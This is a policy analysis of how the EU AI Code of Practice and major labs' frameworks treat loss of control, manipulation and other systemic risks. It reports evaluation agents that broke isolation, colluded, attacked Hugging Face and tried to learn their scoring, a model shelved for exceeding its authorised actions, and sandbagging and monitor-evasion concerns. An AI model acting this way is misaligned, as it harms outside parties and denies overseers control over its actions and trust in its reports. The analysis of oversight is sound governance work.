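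A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level when it fully automates AI research or sustains a fivefold speed-up. Either point is late to discover a control problem. OpenAI also recognises dangers closer to the Code's definition, including sandbagging, autonomous replication and attempts to undermine safeguards, but it lists these as research categories and has not set High or Critical thresholds for them.

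Google DeepMind's misalignment levels come closest to what Measure 4.1 requires. At the lower level, the company needs added safeguards to rule out that a model would undermine human control. At the higher level, it cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs and written reasoning. Both levels measure ability, so they work well while models are too weak to act covertly. Once a model passes the higher level, the company needs evidence about the model's behaviour or a new way to monitor it.

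xAI's criterion has the opposite weakness. As the Future of Life Institute reports, the company aims to keep its model's dishonesty rate on MASK below 1 in 2. The test first establishes what a model treats as true by asking neutral questions, then puts pressure on the model to say something else. The result is easy to measure, but it is a propensity on its own, so it cannot serve as the capability tier that the Code requires. The limit is also lenient, since a model that lies 49% of the time passes.

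A lie on such a test is not necessarily a sign of lost control. A model that defends a false claim because its operator told it to is dishonest but obedient. A model could also honestly tell its operator that it will not shut down, and this would not lower its score on the test.

### What Anthropic found for Claude Opus 5.5

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development and rated the model's misalignment risk "low".

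The finding on pace suggests that the company has not reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it is weak evidence about Opus 5.5 itself. The pace of development depends on all of a company's models, as well as its staff and chips, so a shortage of chips could hide a large contribution from one model. The Code requires a Signatory to say which tier a particular model has reached, so the Signatory also needs tests of that model's own research ability.

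The "low" rating is closer to what the Code calls for, because it can take account of behaviour and safeguards. Measure 3.4 accepts a one-word estimate, but Anthropic's policy does not specify what finding would raise the rating from "low" to "moderate". If the company uses Opus 5.5 as extensively as its misalignment threshold describes, the rating probably also rests on evidence that the model won't sabotage its work, rather than on proof that it can't. That evidence has to be good enough to rule out rare behaviour, which is what testing does least well.

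### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the release after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This is a clear example of not proceeding, as Measure 4.2 requires when a provider finds a risk unacceptable. The report does not say that OpenAI was applying the Code, and the company may have had other reasons too, including concern for its reputation after the summer's incidents.

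The reported decision does not seem to have involved a capability tier. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, and the Preparedness Framework has thresholds only for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. A model could constantly overstep its authority without reaching a higher level in any of these areas. OpenAI's EU framework needs a capability tier for loss of control, but the decision does not refer to one.

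Encouragingly, OpenAI acted on the model's behaviour even though its published thresholds did not require it to. But OpenAI set no limit in advance, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model overstepped its authority, or how much it would have to improve before release. The company could turn the same kind of test into a criterion by stating the maximum acceptable rate of unauthorised actions for a given set of tasks and permissions. The AI Office could then compare the results before and after a fix.

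OpenAI could still use a model internally after shelving its release. A model that exceeds its authority endangers its developer's own systems first. Measure 4.2 covers internal use, so OpenAI would have to show that the risk from that use was acceptable or restrict the model's work.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, began during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. METR investigated the incident and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

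The incident looks like cyber offence because the agents broke into another company's systems. The Code's definition refers to "enabling" attacks, which suggests that someone else carries them out. It mentions malicious actors, but only after the word "includes", and under the glossary such lists are not exhaustive. An attack without a human attacker can therefore fall under the definition if it is large and sophisticated enough. Whether an intrusion at one company was "large-scale" is debatable, though the number of agents supports calling it that.

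Loss of control describes the cause better. OpenAI had authorised a test, but its agents attacked a company that was not part of the test. OpenAI may have been able to shut the agents down at any moment, but that was of little use while it did not know what they were doing. The definition does not require the loss of control to be permanent.

The incident therefore belongs under both cyber offence and loss of control. The agents' cyber skills explain how much they could do, and the failure of control explains why they did it to Hugging Face. A Signatory does not have to choose between the two risks, because the Code requires it to assess all four specified risks and it can use the same event as evidence for more than one. If it combines the estimates, it should avoid counting the same harm twice.

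In practice, the cyber and loss-of-control assessments could both still miss an event like this. A cyber assessment focused on malicious users would examine refusals and access checks, which do little when no user has asked for an attack. A loss-of-control assessment focused on research speed would miss the event because the agents did not need to accelerate anything. Under Measure 2.2, a Signatory can address this by including a scenario in which agents attack an outsider without instructions, and testing its models and safeguards against that scenario in both assessments.

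The Code's incident-reporting rules avoid the problem by classifying events by the harm they cause. For a serious cybersecurity breach, Measure 9.3 generally requires an initial report within five days of the provider becoming aware of its model's involvement. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, the deadline was 25 July, whichever risk category the attack fell under. This assumes that the Code's reporting duty applied to models under test. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act itself applies to such models.

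The "loss of control" label can matter more under other rules. Anthropic (2026), in a proposal for regulating advanced AI, lists a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and separately lists models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. An intrusion that injured nobody would not qualify under the first entry, but it might qualify under the second, or as a catastrophic harm if the damage were great enough.

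The incident is also relevant to other providers, because Measure 7.6 lists serious incidents and near misses involving a "similar model" among the things that can undermine a Signatory's case for accepting its own risks. A provider with comparable agents would have to assess whether its test environments could fail in the same way, and update its Model Report if the findings materially weakened that case.

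### How the Code deals with agents

An agent combines a model with instructions, tools and permissions, and the company that assembles it is often not the one that trained the model. The Code's safety chapter binds the model's provider. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this is a problem because model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only in a particular combination of tools and environment.

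The main example is a small shop in Anthropic's office that the company let Claude run. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who pressed for them. A later version did much better there, then lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but an agent that had performed well in one office failed in another because people there found new ways to exploit it.

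The Code does take account of the tools and other AI systems an agent interacts with. A Signatory must test its model with the tools and software it expects people to use with it. These include tools already used with similar models, if the Signatory knows of them and cannot rule out similar use of its own model. If access to new tools materially changes the case for accepting the risks, the Signatory must update the Model Report. The Code lists collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk, so the coordination seen in July was a foreseeable subject for testing.

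Gardhouse and colleagues consider this framework comparatively comprehensive for finding problems but less useful for preventing them. In their view, the safeguards work better against a single harmful request than against an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy during a long task. A filter can block one dangerous answer, but it may miss a harmful plan if each step looks harmless.

The criticism is fair, though the Code's examples of safeguards do include ways of identifying agents, protocols for communication between them and tools for monitoring incidents. None of these is compulsory, but a Signatory has to choose safeguards that are "appropriate", and relying on filters alone would be hard to justify for long-running agents.

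The acceptable rate of misbehaviour depends on task length. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unauthorised action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such action in a 1,000-step task is about 10%. The same agent could look very safe in a test made up of short tasks. A risk tier that includes propensity should therefore specify task length and the agent's permissions as well as the rate.

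After release, a provider has to monitor its model in products that it runs itself, but it may know much less about agents that other companies build with the model. Those companies set the agents' permissions, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act requires relatively little of businesses that use such systems, mainly that they keep logs and monitor high-risk ones. The provider can partly make up for this in its Model Report, where it lists the conditions that would undermine its case for accepting the risk. If it has tested an agent only on tasks lasting a few hours, without access to payments or critical systems, longer tasks and wider access should be among those conditions.

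## Harmful manipulation

Of the four specified risks, harmful manipulation is the one where the Code goes furthest beyond what companies were already doing. When the Code came out in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for biological weapons, cyber-attacks and AI research, but not for manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked risks three months earlier, and Google DeepMind did not add a manipulation threshold until September.

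### What counts as manipulation

Appendix 1.4 describes the risk as the "strategic distortion" of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers do or believe, particularly in longer conversations and where people do not notice the influence. This description would cover a campaign that used a model to chat with a million voters under false names, or an attempt to mislead the few officials who set interest rates, but not a chatbot that talked one customer into a bad phone contract.

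The definition is less clear about ordinary persuasion, because it lists persuasion as a means without explaining when it becomes distortion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that a person can examine, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for example through fear, false urgency or misrepresented facts. The paper considers manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it disregards people's ability to decide for themselves. A campaign that uses only true facts but selects them to mislead is harder to classify, though "distortion" seems broad enough to cover it.

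Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply when there is only one victim, and no level of risk is acceptable. Under the Code, a model's provider has to consider what others could do with the model on a large scale, and may go ahead if it can justify the risk. A lender whose chatbot frightened indebted customers into new loans might breach Article 5 without posing a systemic risk. A model that could run thousands of fake voters in an online debate could pose a systemic risk under the Code even if nobody had yet used it that way.

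### What the companies have in place

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in April 2025 that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion arguably fails the last two criteria, because propaganda is old and its effects tend to build up slowly and can fade. A company can use such criteria to choose which risks its voluntary policy covers, but the Code does not let Signatories choose among the four specified risks.

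OpenAI's public summary of its EU framework includes a heading for harmful manipulation among its risk tiers but defines no tiers under it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks, but not yet for this one. Its definition mentions influence operations and election interference, but not high-stakes decision-makers. Its examples of severe harm concern deaths and financial damage, which do not suit this risk because election interference might cause no deaths and no measurable financial damage.

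This is not a measurable tier, and omitting the estimate also seems to fall short of Measure 3.4. The full Framework may contain more, but if it defined tiers, OpenAI would have little reason to call its approach exploratory in the summary.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), its 31 July statement on the Code, does not fill the gap. It refers to OpenAI's two frameworks and uses cybersecurity to show how the company's governance works in practice, but does not mention manipulation. The most relevant part covers labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, which can help expose a forged image but probably do less against a persuasive argument.

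Monitoring is useful because a request for a persuasive message about immigration looks much the same whether it comes from a student, a political party or a foreign intelligence service, and an influence operation may become visible only as a pattern across many accounts. But monitoring starts after release, and a company can do little of it once people run the model on their own computers. The Code already requires monitoring in addition to tests.

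The Signatory Taskforce discussed harmful manipulation on 27 March 2026. CADE reported that the AI Office, at its July meeting, discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release evaluations. Monitoring would then supplement those evaluations, whereas OpenAI wants to rely mainly on monitoring.

Google DeepMind (2025) went further by introducing a capability level for manipulation. The level, which Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted in part, covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in identified high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The Code requires capability tiers of this kind, but the wording does not specify how large a change counts as substantial. Google DeepMind (2026) also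 calls the level exploratory. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's policy, added lower warning levels for some risks but not for manipulation. An online analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability, and a vague tier leaves more to that judgement.

The policy also contains a form of marginal-risk clause. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. This argument would be easy to make about persuasion, because several companies' models are already very good at it. It is weaker for a service with a huge audience, which can add risk through its reach alone, though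 Google also lists the scope of the release as a consideration.

Anthropic leaves manipulation out of its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It covers manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which contains a tiered system for evaluating models, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a relevant test. Anthropic gave a version of the model with reduced safety training the tools to run campaigns on a simulated social network with moderation and opponents, including a fake grassroots campaign to suppress voting. Because the model has to carry out a whole campaign, the test is closer to the Code's definition than a test of single messages. Anthropic could use the test to make a tier measurable if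 it tied a particular result to that tier.

### Experiments on persuasion

Google DeepMind's own tests use human participants. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Most participants discussed public policy, investments or nutritional supplements with Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but did not tell it to use these techniques, and they told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information on cards instead.

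In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers instructed it to, and in 8.8% when they did not. It was more persuasive than the cards in both cases, with no significant difference between them. On supplements, the model without the instruction was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. How often a model uses manipulative techniques is therefore a poor guide to how well it changes minds, and a provider that counted only those techniques could overlook a very persuasive model.

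Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others. The team, which includes researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and registered its plans before collecting the data. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

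| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters were well prepared and had strong incentives. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. The coaching then let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

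The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the number of checkable claims closely predicted how persuasive the conversations were. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

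Much of this may be rational persuasion under the distinction that Akbulut and colleagues draw. The study is evidence that the models have an ability someone could use for manipulation, not that they manipulate people. But participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so their scrutiny would offer little protection if someone used that ability to mislead them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

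Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

### From one conversation to a whole society

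A tier has to represent a level of systemic risk, but these experiments measured the effect on individuals who had agreed to take part. In a simple model, if a share *r* of a population has such a conversation and it shifts their attitudes by an average of *s* points, the population's average attitude moves by *r* × *s* points. If *s* is the 1.9 points that lasted for months, a campaign that reached 1% of the population would move the average by 0.019 points, and one that reached 30% would move it by 0.57 points. The larger shift might matter in a close vote, although a shift on an attitude scale is not the same as a shift in votes.

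Reach varies far more than persuasiveness. In the experiments, the immediate effect ranged from about 5 points for random members of the public to about 14 for the AI, a factor of less than three. The share of a population that a campaign reaches can differ by a factor of thousands. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. They point out that platforms can stop some AI systems from reaching their targets, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

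AI could also increase reach by making conversations cheap. A million 14-minute conversations take about 233,000 hours, which would come to £2.8 million in wages at the £12 an hour that the study paid ordinary persuaders. A campaign that used AI would pay for computing instead, and could hold many conversations at once. A test of persuasiveness per conversation does not measure this difference. It also does not show whether the effects add up when people talk to the same chatbot every week, which is still unknown. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help much, because the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite did not find that labels made the messages less persuasive.

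The companies with the most popular chatbots have enormous reach. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A tier designed around misuse by outsiders would not cover this, and the company would in effect be assessing a risk from its own conduct.

Reach matters much less when the targets are high-stakes decision-makers, because changing a few minds may be enough. Neither study tested such people. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand and 7.0 among those who knew less, so expertise may give only limited protection. But officials usually have advisers and can check a claim before they act on it.

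### Whether tiers suit this risk

Critics can argue that the harm from manipulation is too diffuse for tiers. No single conversation causes it, and a capability test cannot show how many people a campaign will reach. A model with a thousand users would fall in the same tier as an equally persuasive one with 500 million. Separating a campaign's effect on an election from other influences is also very hard, so a company could rarely check its tiers against actual damage.

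Defenders of capability tiers can reply that a tier only has to mark the level of capability at which the company must act. A model's reach belongs in the estimate of probability and severity, and the Code lists the number of users among the sources of risk. The harm from biological weapons also depends on things a capability test cannot show, such as how many people want to build one, yet companies still have tiers for that risk. METR's template applies capability tiers to all four specified risks, including manipulation.

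The defenders have the better case, at least for a first tier. A company could start that tier where its model is more persuasive than trained people in an experiment like the one with the debaters. That is measurable, and the baseline is fairly stable, since even coaching barely improved the debaters. But recent models have already passed this point, so the company would also need a higher tier, which it could define by the size of the effect after six months or by success in a simulated campaign like Anthropic's.

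A six-month test would be too slow for most release decisions, and the immediate effect is a poor guide to the lasting one. The 95% interval for the AI's lasting effect ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the initial effect. Even the immediate comparison with the debaters was imprecise, although they held about 1,000 conversations. The AI led by 4.6 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1. If a tier started at a lead of 5 points, a company taking a precautionary approach would have to treat that tier as reached.

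The results may also differ in the EU. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between countries, especially between India and the other two, and none of the three is in the EU. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were about British policies and required fluent English. A provider relying on this evidence would have to repeat some of the tests in EU countries and languages, or allow for the possible difference in its safety margin.

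## Risks outside the four

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four specified risks whose definition mentions fundamental rights, and it covers only harm from influencing people. Signatories can add other risks, such as discrimination, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power, only through the open search in Measure 2.1. They must carry out this search, but they decide which risks to add, so a company can search carefully, add none and still follow the Code.

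### How a further risk gets onto the list

The Signatory first compiles risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic. Besides the examples in Appendix 1.1, it has to take three kinds of information into account:

- general evidence, such as incident databases, scientific literature and consultations with people whom AI models affect;
- what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses;
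- relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel or other bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

The last of these lets the AI Office influence the search without amending the Code. If the Office published a warning about chatbots and self-harm among teenagers, every Signatory would have to consider the warning in its next search, though it could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

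Whether a risk outside the four counts as systemic often depends on whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Concentration of power may well meet this condition. A model that could do the work of thousands of officials might let a small group govern with much less cooperation from others, and a weak model could not do that work. Public mental health is harder to judge, because people can become dependent on a fairly simple chatbot, although a more capable one may have a stronger effect. Discrimination is even harder to judge, since basic recruitment software can also discriminate.

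Once a risk is on the list, the Signatory must fully assess it and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. Leaving the risk off the list avoids this work. Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe how the Signatory searched for risks, but the Code does not expressly require a reason for each risk it considered and rejected, so the AI Office may have to ask for those reasons.

ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, presents the search for risks outside the four as part of a process that providers follow before each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. For training runs, however, the Code usually requires only lighter tests.

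### A criterion that is not a tier

A Signatory may use another kind of criterion for risks outside the four if tiers are unsuitable. For discrimination, it could argue that a tier has to refer to capabilities, and that a model's skill at reading job applications does not show whether it treats applicants equally.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Signatory expects employers to let its model run whole recruitment processes, and has identified large-scale discrimination in hiring as a systemic risk. It gives the model 10,000 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair differ only in the applicants' names, which suggest different ethnic origins. The model invites only the majority-group applicant in 450 pairs and only the minority-group applicant in 330, and treats both applicants alike in the rest.

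The gap in invitation rates is (450 − 330) / 10,000, or 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.7. If the Signatory's criterion were that the upper end of this interval must stay below 2 points, the model would pass. With only 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 2.9 points and the model would fail. Using the upper end therefore gives the Signatory a reason to test thoroughly and builds a margin for chance into the criterion.

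A limit on the gap alone does not account for how many people the model affects. If the model assesses one million minority applicants a year, a gap of 1.2 points means that about 12,000 of them lose an invitation. With four million applicants, the number is about 48,000. The Signatory could instead set a maximum number of lost invitations, *H*. With *N* minority applicants a year, the largest acceptable gap is *H*/*N*. If *H* is 20,000, the limit is 2 points for one million applicants and 0.5 points for four million, so the model would fail in the second case. A tier based only on capability would be the same in both cases.

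This criterion is easy to measure, but a model could pass the test with names and still mark down career breaks, which are more common among women. The Signatory would also have to justify accepting up to 20,000 lost invitations, and the Code contains no figure to start from. The criterion determines whether the company may release the model. It cannot make unequal treatment lawful, so each applicant would keep whatever rights discrimination law provides even if the risk were acceptable under the Code.

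### From six risks to four

The first draft of the Code, which the European Commission published on 14 November 2024, had a compulsory list of six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic. Over the next eight months, the drafters stopped listing two of them separately.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Providers "may identify" more, such as large-scale privacy infringements |
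| Second draft, December 2024 | A list of "selected" risks | A separate list of "additional risks for consideration", including risks to fundamental rights and public security |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, harmful manipulation | An optional list, including discrimination and privacy |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | A compulsory search across five types of risk, with no fixed result |

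In the first draft, the drafters also asked how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They did not yet have an answer.

For a time it was unclear whether the list would stay in the Code. In a note in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office wrote that the concept of systemic risk "must be interpreted and implemented in a uniform manner across all providers", including those that do not sign. It suggested that the lists of risks might fit better in its own guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, so providers that do not sign it have the Act's general duty to assess systemic risks but no commitment to assess these four specifically.

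Accounts differ on whether assessing the risk of discrimination became optional in December or in March. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, was already dissatisfied with the December draft. It counted 30 uses of phrases such as "are encouraged" and asked for "violations of fundamental rights at scale" to become a recognised systemic risk.

Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories would select the risks that were "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". They would have to consider any optional risk that was reasonably foreseeable, but would select it only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

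After the March draft, the chairs planned more workshops with civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final text no longer has an optional list. Signatories must now begin every search for risks with five types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights, and the examples they must draw on include intimate images made without consent. Automated AI research is now classed as a capability that can give rise to systemic risk, and it also appears in the definition of loss of control.

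The final text partly satisfied critics of the March draft. A company can no longer skip the search for other risks, but it can still reject one on the grounds that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The final text also lacks the March draft's requirement that signatories define an unacceptable tier for each selected risk. Some critics had praised that rule and wanted it to cover risks to fundamental rights as well.

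### The dispute over fundamental rights

Much of the criticism of the March draft also applies to the final text, because the specificity test remains. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, accused the drafters of a "narrow interpretation of the AI Act" and argued that they had "removed all incentives for providers to account for risks to fundamental rights". The AI company Hugging Face also objected to the selection of risks. In *EU AI Act*, its comment on the same draft, it wanted companies to be able to concentrate on "risks that present more immediate concerns" instead of predicting technology years ahead.

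The drafters relied on the law's definition of systemic risk. In the statement Zacherl reproduces, the chairs said the "core component" of systemic risk is that it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. They asked the Commission to announce that it would treat the duties as "only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities".

The wording of Article 3(65) mostly supports the drafters over the Center for Democracy & Technology, which wants the scale of a model's impact to matter more than the novelty of its capabilities. The definition mentions reach, but only as one way in which a risk can have a significant impact. The risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a widely used model does not pose a systemic risk merely because it spreads an old problem to more people.

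The meaning of "specific" is less certain. If a risk qualifies only when weaker models cannot cause it, harmful manipulation may not belong among the four, because models behind the frontier can also write persuasive propaganda. If a risk only has to grow substantially with capability, manipulation qualifies more easily, and some forms of discrimination might too. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against the dialect. This is evidence that more capable models are not always fairer, but it does not show that the prejudice is confined to the most advanced models or how much harm it does in the EU.

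The Act itself gives critics a stronger argument. Recital 110, which explains lawmakers' intent, mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of general-purpose models. The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider may have to report a harm whose risk it never assessed. The specificity test still applies, but these passages make it hard to argue that lawmakers wanted providers to consider only weapons and loss of control.

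The March draft also gave a practical reason for making these risks optional: they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The Center for Democracy & Technology reviewed those laws and found gaps in each.

| Law | What it offers | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | Risk management that covers fundamental rights | Many products built on a model are not high-risk, and the maker of the product usually cannot change the model |
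| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on the use of personal data | Whether it applies to a given model has to be decided case by case |
| Digital Services Act | Risk assessments that include fundamental rights | Applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | Rules for designated "gatekeepers" | Contains no assessment of risks to fundamental rights |

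The gap in the high-risk rules matters most. A recruitment company that builds on a general-purpose model can test its product for bias and add a filter, but it cannot retrain the model or inspect all the training data, as the model's provider can. If the provider does not assess the risk, the duty falls on a company that has fewer ways to reduce it. These gaps weaken the claim that other laws already deal with the problem, though they do not prove that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk should fill them.

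A long compulsory list of risks would also add to the workload of testing. The March draft contained a principle of proportionality, under which measures should not impose an excessive burden. Appendix 1.1 of the final Code gives about a dozen examples of risks, counting the various kinds of harmful content as one. The Code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, so a single team that tested a model for twelve risks one after another would need 240 business days, about a working year. Several teams could work in parallel, and many of the risks would probably not qualify for full testing, but the list would still spread a small supply of qualified evaluators more thinly.

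This is a good reason for a short list, though not for these particular four. Adding only large-scale discrimination would have meant five risks, one fewer than in the first draft. Outside evaluators would then have tested for it too. A joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) complained that outside assessments under the March draft covered only risks that the provider had identified. This is broadly true of the final text as well, since evaluators test the model for the risks on the Signatory's list. They might notice something else during open-ended testing, but the Code does not task them with checking whether the list is complete.

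The drafters have the stronger legal argument, since they could not make every serious harm a systemic risk. But the critics are right that the result depends heavily on whether companies are willing to look for risks that would create more work for them.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images of real people that users made with Grok, the AI model built into the platform. It acted under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Grok's developer, xAI, belongs to the same group as X and has signed the Safety and Security Chapter.

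The case seems to confirm that other laws can deal with harms to rights. But the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so its choice of law does not show that those rules would have been unsuitable. In addition, the Digital Services Act applied only because Grok was part of a platform with a very large number of users. If a small app had used the same model, its users could have made the same images, but neither the app nor xAI would have had these duties.

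It is debatable whether intimate images made without consent belong on xAI's list of systemic risks under the Code. Appendix 1.1 mentions them, so xAI has to consider them. They can spread to millions of people within hours and are almost impossible to remove completely, which fits several of the contributing characteristics. But much smaller image generators, which people can run on their own computers, can also produce them. On a strict reading, the risk is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities, and the contributing characteristics cannot make up for that.

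On this reading, intimate images could never qualify, so there would be little point in requiring Signatories to consider them. The Code calls for an interpretation that serves its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which may favour a looser test. A provider could then ask whether its model makes such images much more realistic or lets people produce them in a few clicks. Even this test might not settle the matter, because ease of use often depends more on the product than on the model's capabilities.

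The chapter's focus on models is a further difficulty. A recital in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) limits its relevance to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems". For example, a chatbot may pass a request for a picture to a separate image generator. If that generator is not itself in the systemic-risk class, the chapter does not apply to it directly, but the main model's provider would still have to consider it as a tool the model can access.

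The rules on serious incidents are easier to apply because they do not depend on whether the risk is on the Signatory's list. Under Measure 9.3, a Signatory generally has 15 days to report that its model has led to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. It must then consider the incident in its next search for risks. If the breach is serious enough, this reporting can bring the images to the AI Office's attention, but only after people have been harmed.

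Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make fake sexual images of real people. A ban suits this harm better than an acceptance criterion, because a criterion like the one for recruitment would require a company to state how many people may appear in such images, and no justification for that number would be convincing. This supports the drafters' view that some harms need separate rules.

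The timing supports the critics, because the ban took effect more than ten months after the Commission opened its investigation, even though the drafters had raised the issue of these images in November 2024. A compulsory assessment could have required providers to test their safeguards earlier. The ban also applies to AI systems, so a company that only supplies a model to others may still need to consider how to prevent this use at the model level.

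### What Signatories have published

None of the public frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI seems to set an acceptance criterion for a risk outside the four. The closest equivalents are the thresholds for automated AI research, a risk that the Code's first draft listed separately.

One reason is that most of these frameworks grew out of voluntary policies on catastrophic risks. Criteria such as OpenAI's requirement that harm be severe and either immediate or irreversible tend to exclude discrimination, which can build up through many small decisions. METR's template for companies has the same emphasis, describing a hypothetical developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks".

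The companies have probably concluded that no further risk qualifies, or have not yet developed criteria for one. Either explanation is in tension with the Commission's August 2026 announcement, which named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four. The full Frameworks may contain more than the public versions, but a company that had added a fifth risk would be unlikely to leave it out of a summary that covers the other four.

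The AI Office can learn more from the Model Reports, which must describe each company's search for risks. It could compare the searches of companies whose models have similar capabilities and uses. If one company classed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk and another did not, the AI Office would have a concrete reason to ask the second to explain. If every company rejected the risk on the same strict reading of "specific", the AI Office would have to decide whether it agreed.

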